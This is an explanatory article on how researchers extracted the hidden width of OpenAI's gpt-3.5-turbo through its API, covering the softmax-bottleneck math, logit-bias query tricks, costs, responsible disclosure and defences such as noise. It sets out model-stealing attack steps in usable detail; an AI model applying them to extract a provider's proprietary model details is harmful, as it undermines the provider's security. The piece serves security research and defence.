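# How researchers inferred the size of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from its public API in 2024

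## How can a model's answers reveal its size?

On 14 March 2024, Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta of the University of Southern California (USC) published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, which shows that paying customers can work out a language model's width even when the company keeps the model on its own servers. Using only the probabilities that OpenAI returned, they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had never disclosed, at about 4,096. Three days earlier, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) had described nearly the same method but withheld their figure for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request.

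### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

Customers use a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which takes in their text and returns the model's output. They have no direct access to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens in its vocabulary, v, is 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for GPT-4. Given a prompt, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the v numbers are positive and add up to 1. The model's full output for a prompt is the complete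 list of these v probabilities.

APIs report probabilities as logarithms, or logprobs. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean the token is less likely. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts headlines by subject. For a headline about a tennis champion who plays in an orchestra, the token "Art" has a logprob of -0.028, or a probability of 97%, and "Sports" has -4.28, or 1.4%. Customers could request no more than the five most likely tokens at each position.

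Before computing any logits, the model condenses the whole prompt into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. The number d is called the embedding size, hidden dimension or width. In the LLaMA family, it ranges from 4,096 in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. The method depends on the vocabulary being larger than the width, and even in the largest LLaMA model the vocabulary is about four times as large.

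Developers used to routinely publish a model's width, d, in their papers. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a blog post about the USC result, describes how they began to keep even rough parameter counts confidential. Carlini and colleagues recount that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave two reasons for withholding such details. One was competition, since these models are expensive to train, and the other was safety, since knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack. Width is sensitive because it tends to correlate with total size. Anyone who knows the width and number of layers of a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) can make a fair guess at its parameter count.

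### Why every output lies in a space of d dimensions

The last step before the softmax is a single matrix multiplication:

logits = Wh

Here h is the vector of d numbers, and W is the softmax matrix, which Carlini and colleagues call the embedding projection layer. W is a table with d columns and v rows, one row per token. The logits are the first column of W times the first number in h, plus the second column times the second number, and so on through all d columns. The columns stay the same for every prompt, so the computation that produces h, however elaborate, can change only the d multipliers. Lists of v numbers in general fill a v-dimensional space, but this model's logits always lie in a d-dimensional slice of it, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image.

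A toy model makes this concrete. Let d = 2 and v = 4, and let W have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, -1). Three prompts produce three hidden vectors:

| Hidden vector h | Logits | Probabilities | Logprobs minus their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, -1 | 0.089, 0.242, 0.657, 0.012 | -0.25, 0.75, 1.75, -2.25 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0.237, 0.032, 0.644, 0.087 | 0.50, -1.50, 1.50, -0.50 |
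| (2, -1) | 2, -1, 1, 3 | 0.242, 0.012, 0.089, 0.657 | 0.75, -2.25, -0.25, 1.75 |

The bottom row of logits equals the middle row minus the top row in all four places. A customer who saw these logits, without knowing W or h, would find that the third output is a combination of the first two, and so is any further output. The rank of a collection of outputs is the size of the largest group in which no output is a combination of the others. Here the rank stops rising at 2, which is the model's width.

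Carlini and colleagues prove in two lines that the rank of any collection of logit vectors is at most d, and that it equals d if W and the collected hidden vectors both use all d dimensions. They consider it very unlikely that a large model would leave any dimension unused. The proof doesn't depend on the details of earlier layers, but it does assume that the final layer is an ordinary linear one, as it is in nearly all published language models.

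A real API returns logprobs, not logits, so the pattern has to survive the softmax. It does, because the softmax loses very little. A token's logprob is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum that the softmax divides by, and that sum is the same for every token in the output. The logprobs for a prompt are therefore the logits, all shifted by one unknown constant. Subtracting the average logprob removes the constant. Statisticians call this the centred log-ratio transform:

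clr(p)_i = log p_i - (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_v) / v

The last column of the table shows the result, and its bottom row is still the middle row minus the top one. In some models the subtraction could remove one dimension, but never more. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) prove in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that shifting each output by its own constant changes the rank by at most 1, which hardly matters for a width in the thousands.

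The same fact can be stated more neatly in terms of vector spaces. Leinster (2016), in *How the Simplex is a Vector Space*, points out that lists of positive probabilities summing to 1 form a vector space. "Adding" two lists in that space means multiplying them token by token and rescaling the products to sum to 1. Finlayson's explainer *The Softmax Function is Linear* shows that, under this rule, the softmax of a sum is the "sum" of the softmaxes. In the table, for example, multiplying the probabilities in the top and bottom rows and rescaling the products gives the middle row.

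Yang and colleagues named the limit the softmax bottleneck and regarded it as a defect. They argued that language depends so heavily on context that the true table of logprobs probably has a rank far above d. If so, no model with this final layer can reproduce the table, however good its other layers are. At the time, d was typically in the hundreds and v could reach 100,000. They proposed averaging several softmaxes, which breaks the linear pattern and lifts the limit. They conceded that their hypothesis about language was hard to prove, but the bound on a model's own outputs doesn't depend on it, and that bound is all anyone needs to measure a width. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states that the bound applies to transformers in general, and *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the narrow layer also distorts the training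 signal on its way back into the model.

### Counting dimensions when the numbers are rounded

The arithmetic in the toy example is exact, but production models compute with 16 or even 8 bits per number. Because of rounding, no output is an exact combination of the others, so a naive count of the rank would go up with every new prompt.

The remedy is singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds the independent directions in which a set of vectors varies and orders them by how much variation each accounts for. The singular values measure the variation in each direction. With exact numbers, the rank is the number of singular values above zero. The three logit vectors in the table have singular values of 6.71, 3.87 and 0, so their rank is 2.

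Suppose rounding changes the last logit in the table from 3 to 3.01. The singular values become 6.71, 3.88 and 0.003. The rank is now technically 3, but it is effectively still 2, because the third value is more than 1,000 times smaller than the second, while the first two differ by a factor of less than 2. Carlini and colleagues sort the singular values, find the largest ratio between neighbours, and count the values before that drop to estimate the model's width. They illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose width is known to be 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts there is no such drop, because every output still adds a direction. Beyond 2,048 prompts, the number of large singular values stops growing.

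So the customer has to collect more than d outputs without knowing d in advance. Finlayson and colleagues found that about 1,000 extra outputs were enough to make the drop visible. A corrupted output looks like a new direction, so collection errors push the estimate up instead of canceling out.

### Rebuilding a full output from five logprobs

OpenAI's API returned only five of the 100,000 logprobs at each position. Customers got around this limit with logit bias, an option that let them add a number to the logits of tokens they chose before the softmax. The option exists for routine purposes such as keeping unwanted words out of a reply. OpenAI accepted values from -100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens per request. Until the company blocked this method in March 2024, the returned logprobs included the effect of the bias.

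In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already used logit bias to recover full outputs, which they needed to infer the hidden instructions that a service places before a customer's text. Their main procedure works even without logprobs. They set the model to always return its most likely token, add a bias to another token, and check whether the model returns that token instead. The smallest bias that causes the switch equals the gap between the two tokens' logits.

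If three tokens have logits 4, 0 and -1, the third trails the first by 5. To measure that gap, a customer might try a bias of 4, which is too little to make the third token the top one, then 8, which is enough, then 6, which is also enough, and keep halving the interval until it closes on 5. Doing this for every token yields every gap, and the softmax of the gaps is the full output. The number of calls needed is the vocabulary size times the bits of precision wanted, or two million for 100,000 tokens at 20 bits. Morris and colleagues showed that the search works on a copy of Llama-2 behind a simulated API, but not that it was affordable on a commercial service. An appendix to their paper gives a faster version for APIs that return the top two probabilities, which takes about one call per token.

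With five logprobs per call, the USC team brought this down to a quarter of a call per token. The customer first sends the prompt with no bias and notes the likeliest token and its probability, p_top. The customer then sends the same prompt again with a large bias b on four other tokens. The bias lifts those four into the top five, the former favourite keeps the remaining place, and the API returns logprobs for all of them. With a prime marking probabilities after the bias, the original probability of each of the four is

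p_i = exp(log p'_i - b - log p'_top + log p_top)

The formula works because the softmax divides every token's value by the same sum. Adding the bias changes that sum by an amount the customer can't see, but subtracting one logprob from another in the same response cancels it. The difference, log p'_i - log p'_top, equals the gap between the two original logits plus b. Subtracting b gives the original gap, and adding log p_top to that gives the original logprob.

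For the tokens with logits 4, 0 and -1, the first call gives p_top = 0.9756. A bias of 10 on the third token raises its logit to 9, and the second call gives p'_3 = 0.9932 and p'_top = 0.00669. The third token's original log-probability is therefore -0.0068 - 10 + 5.0068 - 0.0247 = -5.0247, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0066. Applying the softmax directly to 4, 0 and -1 gives the same result.

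The four-per-call method uses one of the five places for a reference token whose probability is already known. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, derives a formula that uses all five for new tokens. In theory, this takes 20,000 calls instead of 25,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000. But the formula relies on the probability left over for all the other tokens, which can be of the order of 10^-40 under a bias of 100. A computer that subtracts the five returned probabilities from 1 gets rounding error instead. Carlini and colleagues, who also measure everything against a reference token, had a similar problem with their own five-per-call method. It recovered logits to 11.5 bits of precision, against 23 for the four-per-call method, and needed more than twice as many queries because so many had to be repeated.

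OpenAI's API also did not always return the same numbers for the same request. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens without a bias. The gap between those two tokens' logprobs stays the same when other tokens are biased but differs slightly between copies, so it identifies the copy that produced the response. This uses up another of the five places, and the customer has to keep sending requests until one copy has returned logprobs for the whole vocabulary. The researchers estimated that this would take an average of about 133,000 calls per output with four copies and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

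There are two ways to avoid paying that for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues note that the count doesn't require the whole vocabulary, since the logits of any selection of more than d tokens will almost always have the same rank as the full set. For customers who want full outputs, the USC team found that once they have d independent ones, they can work out any later output from roughly d of its entries.

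In the toy model, suppose a customer already has the top two rows of the table and learns that, for a new prompt, the second token's logprob is 5 below the first's and the third's equals the first's. The corresponding gaps are +1 and +2 in the top row, and -2 and +1 in the middle row. The only mixture that fits both new gaps is twice the middle row minus the top row, which makes the fourth token's logprob equal to the first's. The customer can therefore work out the fourth logprob without requesting it. In a real model, this reduces the number of logprobs the customer must request for each new output by a factor of about v/d, which is roughly 100 for Pythia-70m, one of the smallest open models.

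## How large was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and how firm is the estimate?

Finlayson and colleagues first tried the count on several open models from the Pythia family, whose widths were already known and ranged from 512 to 1,024. They gave each model many different single-token prompts. For every model, the singular values fell sharply at exactly the published width.

Between 1 and 19 February 2024, they then collected nearly 6,000 outputs from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo, the newest at the time. The singular values dropped again, this time somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The better-known figure of 4,096 is the team's guess based on that measured range.

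OpenAI's API gave varying answers to the same query, so the team had to sort the answers by which copy of the model produced them. Different prompts could safely go to different copies, because the copies share a softmax matrix and their outputs lie in the same d-dimensional space, apart from rounding. But an output pieced together from two copies' answers can fall outside that space and add a spurious dimension to the count.

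### What the measurement cost

The USC team estimated the costs for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. For cases where answers vary, the team used four copies of the model.

| Procedure | API calls per full output | Price of the model's image |
|---|---|---|
| Search without logprobs | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| Five new tokens per call | 20,000 | $410 |
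| Four new tokens per call | 25,000 | $512 |
| Three new tokens per call, four copies | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Any later output, once the customer has the image | 800 | – |

The last column is the price of 4,096 full outputs at $5 per million calls. The top row looks too low because it allows only eight steps per token. The team wanted to narrow a gap of up to 100 down to a millionth, a factor of 10^8, and eight is the base-10 logarithm of that factor. A search that halves the interval at each step needs the base-2 logarithm, or about 27 steps. That makes 2.7 million calls per output and about $54,000 for all 4,096 outputs.

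Finding the width alone is much cheaper than finding the image because it doesn't require the whole vocabulary. The customer needs about d × d logprobs instead of v × d, which is 24 times fewer with these numbers. This reduces the cost for an API with four copies from $2,724 to about $110. Collecting some extra is prudent, but 6,000 outputs of 6,000 tokens each would still cost only about $240, compared with about $4,000 to read the whole vocabulary for 6,000 prompts. The paper's abstract puts the cost for gpt-3.5-turbo at under $1,000, which is easily enough to find the width.

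### Exact results for five other OpenAI models

Unlike the USC team, Carlini and colleagues could check their answers with OpenAI, which had given them permission to test five models and confirmed that all five widths were exactly correct. The researchers published three of the widths because OpenAI had deprecated those models by then, and withheld the two for GPT-3.5.

| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
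|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The query counts are round upper bounds, too coarse to work out the withheld widths. OpenAI's older embedding models, also named ada and babbage, provide a separate hint about the widths of those two models. The embedding models turned a text into a vector for uses such as search, and according to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *What version of GPT is text-embedding-ada-002 based on?*, their vectors contained 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.

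The ada and babbage data were clean enough to show a difference of a single dimension. Many models apply LayerNorm just before the last layer. LayerNorm subtracts the hidden vector's average from each of its entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed vector, which hides the loss. When Carlini and colleagues subtracted the mean output from all the outputs, the fixed vector canceled out and the measured width fell by one, as expected with LayerNorm. Models that use the main alternative, RMSNorm, show no such fall because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average.

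The team also tested the method on six open models, with direct access to their logits. For five of them the result was exact or off by one, including Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B, which are both 4,096 wide. The exception was GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its nominal width is 768, but the method estimated 757. The researchers found that the model's hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions over 10,000 queries. At higher numerical precision, all 768 directions appeared, but the vectors varied very little in the last dozen or so. So the method measures the width that a model effectively uses, which can be slightly less than the width its designers chose.

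The USC team measured version 0125, which is not in the table. Of the two GPT-3.5 models that are, version 1106 came before 0125, and the instruct model is a separate product. OpenAI's confirmation is good evidence that the method can recover the exact width of a GPT-3.5 model through the API, but it doesn't show whether 0125 was 4,096 wide. If OpenAI kept the same width from 1106 to 0125, Carlini's team knows the answer, but the width may have changed. Finlayson and colleagues warned that the model's size and architecture could have changed over time, because OpenAI was actively developing it and its price kept falling. Version 0125 came with a price cut, announced in OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates*.

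### Why 4,096, if the drop came after 4,600?

The USC team estimated a width below their measurement for two reasons. Developers traditionally set the width to a power of two, and the nearest one below the drop is 2^12, or 4,096. Corrupted outputs, from either the team's own code or OpenAI's servers, could also have raised the measurement. If there were 504 of them, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600.

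Model widths are not powers of two consistently enough to support this argument. Carlini and colleagues found a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, and the open models they tested include GPT-2 XL, which has a width of 1,600. Two of the four LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. Babbage-002 is the most relevant counterexample because it comes from OpenAI and has the same vocabulary size as gpt-3.5-turbo.

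The widths 1,536, 5,120 and 6,656 are all multiples of 512. So is 4,608 (9 × 512), which lies inside the range where the singular values dropped and would fit the measurement without any large number of corrupted outputs. A preference for round numbers is therefore not enough to choose 4,096 over 4,608, though 4,608 isn't necessarily right either.

If 504 outputs were corrupted, they would make up more than 8% of the sample. Nearly every one would also need a different error, because errors that all point in the same direction add only one dimension in total. Ordinary rounding is an unlikely cause, since Carlini and colleagues got exactly 4,096 for two open models of that width running at 16-bit precision. The errors would have to come from how the team collected the outputs. That is possible, because the API's answers varied and the team had many chances to combine parts of two copies into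 one output by mistake. However, Carlini and colleagues got exact widths for two GPT-3.5 models through OpenAI's API.

A simple way to tell the two explanations apart is to repeat the count on part of the sample. If the true width is 4,096 and a steady 8.4% of outputs are corrupt, the drop should come at about 4,516 with 5,000 outputs and at 4,600 with 6,000. If the true width is 4,608, the drop should not move. The paper gives the drop's position for only one sample.

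The researchers have since become more careful with the number. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) lists gpt-3.5-turbo with a width of 4,650, which a footnote describes as an "estimated size upper limit", and uses the same figure in its cost estimate for the model. The true width could still be slightly higher, because some of GPT-2 Small's directions were too faint to detect. If gpt-3.5-turbo had the same share of undetectable directions, a count of 4,650 would correspond to a nominal width of about 4,720. However, none of the larger models that Carlini and colleagues tested had this problem, so an upper limit of about 4,650 is much better supported than a width of 4,096.

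### From width to number of parameters

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had around 7 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for any given token. They based this on its estimated width of 4,096, because most known transformers (the standard architecture for language models) of that width, such as Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B, have about that many parameters.

A standard approximation shows how much depends on the number of layers, which the method doesn't measure. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, with four matrices of d × d numbers, and a feed-forward part, with two matrices of d × 4d. Together they hold 4d² + 8d² = 12d² parameters, so a model with L layers has

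parameters ≈ 12 × L × d²

For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the formula gives 174 billion, against an official figure of 175 billion. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the results depend on which width and depth one assumes:

| Layers | Width 4,096 | Width 4,608 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.4 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 96 | 19.3 billion | 24.5 billion |

The softmax matrix adds another 0.4 billion parameters for a vocabulary of 100,000, and so does the table of input vectors if the model stores it separately. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the total comes to about 7 billion, in line with the team's suggestion. The uncertainty about depth affects this estimate far more than the dispute over width. Going from 32 layers to 96 triples it, while choosing 4,608 over 4,096 raises it by about a quarter.

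The USC team dismissed very different parameter counts because they would make the model abnormally narrow or wide for its number of layers, and such models often perform worse. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because OpenAI has built an unusually narrow model before. LLaMA 7B and GPT-3 both have 128 units of width per layer, while a model with 96 layers and a width of 4,096 would have only 43. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, has 33.

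With 96 layers, the model would have almost exactly 20 billion parameters, the other figure in circulation. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* reported that figure from a Microsoft paper on code models, which listed it for the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The Microsoft researchers withdrew their paper, explaining that they had taken the number from a Forbes article and had no direct knowledge of the model's size. The Forbes article was also published before gpt-3.5-turbo was released. So the width doesn't rule out 20 billion, but there is no good independent evidence for it.

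The parameter estimate assumes a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward parts, called experts, and sends each token through only one or a few of them. This doesn't change the last layer, so the method gives the same width however many experts there are. For example, a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and eight experts per layer, using one expert per token, has 4d² + 8 × 8d² = 68d² parameters per layer, or 36.5 billion in all, but uses only 6.4 billion for any one token. Finlayson and colleagues noted this caveat, which is why they referred to active parameters and said that the full count could be much higher.

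The singular values can also overstate the number of dimensions that carry content. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes models in which a narrower, nonlinear layer limits how much information reaches the last layer, but the singular values still show the last layer's full width. There is no evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo had such a narrower layer, but the singular values alone couldn't have revealed it.

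### Can anyone still check?

GPT-3.5 Turbo still had no official public parameter count in April 2026. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they could recall, and listed no known parameter count for gpt-3.5-turbo. Li's method doesn't use logprobs, so in principle it could check the size independently, but it is imprecise. Li calibrated it on 93 open models and found that the true size could easily be three times larger or smaller than the estimate. An estimate of 7 billion parameters would therefore be compatible with anything from 2.3 to 21 billion, a range that includes nearly every dense model considered above.

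Researchers also cannot simply repeat the measurement. OpenAI blocked the cheap way of collecting full outputs in March 2024 and retired the models in 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and babbage-002, and 23 October for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), published on 7 October, reported that the September shutdowns had gone ahead. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed any GPT-3.5 model among its upcoming shutdowns, which implies that gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 was also shut down on schedule.

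OpenAI says developers can sometimes pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Without that access, any new analysis has to rely on logprobs collected earlier. Carlini and colleagues deleted theirs for GPT-3.5 as a security measure. Repeating the count on part of the sample, however, would require only the outputs that the USC team collected in February 2024.

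## How was the weakness disclosed, and what did OpenAI and Google change?

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of commercial models such as ChatGPT. They built a working version in November. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that were not vulnerable, because a variant of the method might have worked there. They then waited 90 days, the usual time security researchers give a company to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google changed its API after that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Carlini and colleagues posted their paper on 11 March, and the USC team posted theirs on 14 March.

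### How the two teams dealt with OpenAI

Carlini's team asked for permission before measuring anything. The five OpenAI models were the only production models they had permission to test, so their paper contains no measurements of PaLM-2, a Google model with the same weakness, even though eight of the 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Another author, Eric Wallace, is listed under OpenAI in the conference version. For babbage-002 and the two GPT-3.5 models, the team measured the width but did not extract the rest of the last layer, to keep the weights secure. They deleted their data after OpenAI confirmed the results. They sent advance copies of the paper to every provider that might be affected.

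The USC team collected their data in February, while Carlini's team was still waiting and before OpenAI had fixed the flaw. The final version of the USC paper doesn't mention notifying OpenAI in advance or getting its permission. It includes an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model family whose widths OpenAI had asked Carlini's team to withhold. OpenAI had fixed the flaw 11 days before the USC paper came out, so readers could no longer use the cheap method on OpenAI's models.

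Carlini and colleagues defended publication by arguing that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it. They cited the USC paper as evidence that malicious actors would probably find it too. The same evidence suggests that withholding the number could have only a limited effect, because a university group got a rough figure without OpenAI's cooperation. Withholding it did keep the exact widths of the two GPT-3.5 models out of both papers.

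### What stopped working in March 2024

OpenAI kept both logit bias and logprobs but separated them. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer worked out that since 3 March, a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs that OpenAI's API returned. A customer could still force a rare token into the text, but not into the short list of tokens returned with logprobs. The method for rebuilding full outputs at four tokens per call depended on forcing tokens into that list.

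At about the same time, OpenAI let customers see more of the unbiased list. A participant in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* reported that from 4 March the API returned up to 20 logprobs per position instead of five. If logit_bias had still affected the list, each call could have covered 19 new tokens, reducing the calls for a vocabulary of 100,000 from 25,000 to about 5,300. But customers could no longer choose which tokens were returned, and counting the model's dimensions requires logprobs for the same several thousand tokens from every prompt.

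The change also broke some ordinary uses. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a developer wanted the probability a model gave to each option from A to E in multiple-choice questionnaires. Previously, the developer could get these by adding a bias of 100 to all five letters. Equal biases leave the gaps between the five logits unchanged, so the returned logprobs showed the options' relative probabilities. After the change, the same request returned logprobs for "B", "The", "Option" and two variants of "B" with a space or quotation mark in front. B had a probability of 99.995%, and A, C, D and E were missing. Requesting 20 logprobs might have recovered some of them, but only those that ranked in the top 20 without the bias. Another participant explained that OpenAI had stopped returning biased logprobs because researchers could use them to work out a model's parameters.

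Google's change is harder to reconstruct. According to Carlini and colleagues, Google, like OpenAI, limited requests that combined logit bias with logprobs. Google's later Gemini API had no logit bias option, which annoyed a developer who was moving a company's products over from OpenAI. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, the developer explained that many of those products used the option to ban words or to restrict a model to answers such as yes and no. Someone replying on Google's forum promised to pass the request to the product team.

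Google also limited the use of logprobs for a time. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer using Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the daily limit after three calls. The error message didn't include a reason for the limit, so it may have been unrelated to model stealing.

### What each defence costs

Removing logit bias altogether would have been the surest change to the API, because when the USC team wrote their paper, nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it. But customers use logit bias to ban words, force answers into a fixed format and even imitate fine-tuning (further training of a model for a particular task). Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a block-list, which would let customers ban tokens but not promote them, but this would prevent many of the other uses.

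A milder option is to block requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, which would not affect customers who need only one of them. OpenAI had done something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", an option that repeats the prompt in the response. However, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack would be only ten times more expensive without the combination. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would then have cost $8,000 instead of $800, which is too much for a curious student, but a competitor could still afford it.

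Finlayson and colleagues also argued that restricting or removing logprobs only makes it more expensive to extract a model's image. They suggested that OpenAI appeared to be relying on the inefficiency of the remaining methods. Once someone has paid to extract the image, they can publish it, and everyone else can then rebuild full outputs cheaply. The first extraction would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. Carlini and colleagues' fastest method without logprobs takes 3.7 queries per logit, or about $7,600 for the whole image at the USC team's price of $5 per million calls. The provider could stop a published copy from working by retraining the last layer, which changes the image.

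Rate limits are difficult to implement as a defense. A provider could cap the number of requests with logit bias for any one prompt, so that customers never collect enough logits to count the dimensions. For a model with a width of 4,096, a cap of 819 requests at five logits each would keep a customer just short of that number. But Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a cap based on the true width would reveal that width. The provider would also have to store every customer's requests and pool them across accounts, since one person can open many, and the pooled records would create privacy risks. Instead of a fixed cap, a provider could use software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests, but attackers have often evaded such detectors.

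A provider can instead change the model. Carlini and colleagues proposed adding extra columns to the softmax matrix after training and feeding them random numbers, with weights too small to affect the text noticeably. They made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. This method can only make a model look wider than it is, so a customer still learns an upper limit on its width. It would also produce a reading much like the USC team's, with a clear drop somewhat above a round number. OpenAI had known about the weakness for weeks when the USC team took that reading, but neither team reported that OpenAI had widened the layer.

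Redesigning the last layer would stop the method completely but take far more resources. One way is to split the layer in two with a nonlinear step in between, which breaks the linear pattern. In Carlini and colleagues' version, the second part has more columns than there are tokens in the vocabulary. For 100,000 tokens, that means over 10 billion parameters, more than the USC team attributed to the whole of gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson and colleagues pointed to models that read and write single bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, fewer than the width of any large model, so the outputs can fill the whole space and their rank doesn't reveal the width. The provider would have to train a new model from scratch, but switching to bytes would also remove some other problems caused by large vocabularies.

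### Hiding the width with noise

Noise in the logits adds extra directions, which can hide the drop in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues expected that enough noise would stop the method but worried that it would damage the model. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, July 2026) tested which kinds of noise hide the width of Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096.

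Several obvious defenses failed. If the provider draws fresh noise for every request, a customer can average it out by repeating the same prompt, which began to work at around 40 repeats. Adding one fixed set of noise values to every output barely changes the rank. Multiplying the logits by random factors of up to 11 badly damaged the text and still left the width visible.

Boyle and colleagues borrowed their solution from watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in a model's text by slightly changing its logits. The provider generates the noise from a secret key and the model's hidden vector. The noise varies between prompts but is always the same for a given prompt, so a customer can't remove it by repeating the prompt and averaging the results. Before adding the noise, the provider multiplies the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4 and passes them through the softplus function,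 ln(1 + e^x), which keeps them in order and squeezes negative values towards zero. This step makes the most likely tokens more likely to keep the highest logits after the noise is added, but it offers no protection on its own because a customer can reverse it.

The researchers measured the damage using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and perplexity, which is lower when a larger model finds the text more predictable. They also measured how much probability shifted between tokens.

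| Version of Mistral-7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Probability moved | Did an attack find the width? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.78% | 3.40 | 0% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.28% | 3.58 | 14% | No |
| Fixed value of 3 added to a tenth of tokens | 44.75% | 6.43 | 47% | No |
| Softplus, then a fixed value of 1 on a quarter of tokens | 56.67% | 3.35 | 50% | Approximately |
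| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter of tokens | 56.55% | 3.37 | 50% | No |

The researchers recommend the version in the last row. It appears to do little harm for customers who only want text, lowering the MMLU score by 1.2 points. Customers who use the logprobs would be affected far more. Half of the probability ends up on different tokens, so a reported 90% would no longer mean that the original model gave that token a 90% probability. The plain Gaussian noise in the second row distorts the probabilities much less, but the researchers thought that cleverer averaging might defeat it. Their evidence for the recommended version is that their own attacks on it failed, and they left the search for better attacks to later work.

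### What providers offer now

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older text API, still listed logit bias with its old range and up to 20 logprobs per position. OpenAI's help pages also still explain how to use logit bias, for instance to make the word "pot" less likely in a sentence about making soup.

Support varies by model, however, especially among reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In a developer's test described in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but not logprobs. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI allowed logprobs only when the customer turned reasoning off. According to OpenAI, customers can turn reasoning off with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the same rule applies to the newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol return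 no logprobs.

Google, by contrast, expanded access to logprobs. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, could request logprobs for up to 20 alternatives per position. Dong recommended using them to flag doubtful classifications for human review and to check how well retrieved documents supported an answer. Google's newer Interactions API may reduce that access. A developer switching to it reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that the logprobs settings had disappeared.

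Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias. DeepInfra, a smaller provider, still offers log probabilities for up to 20 alternatives per token (*Log Probabilities*), but it mainly hosts open models, whose widths are already public.

Logprobs can reveal other details even when the customer can't bias them. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used the 20 values from a single call to identify the number format of a model's logits. They found a 32-bit format in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a 16-bit format in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They considered this safe to publish, partly because the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer returned logprobs by then. Boyle and colleagues note that there are still workarounds for getting full outputs, even though the major providers have removed the requests that Carlini's team used.

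## Is the leak a threat to providers or a tool for their customers?

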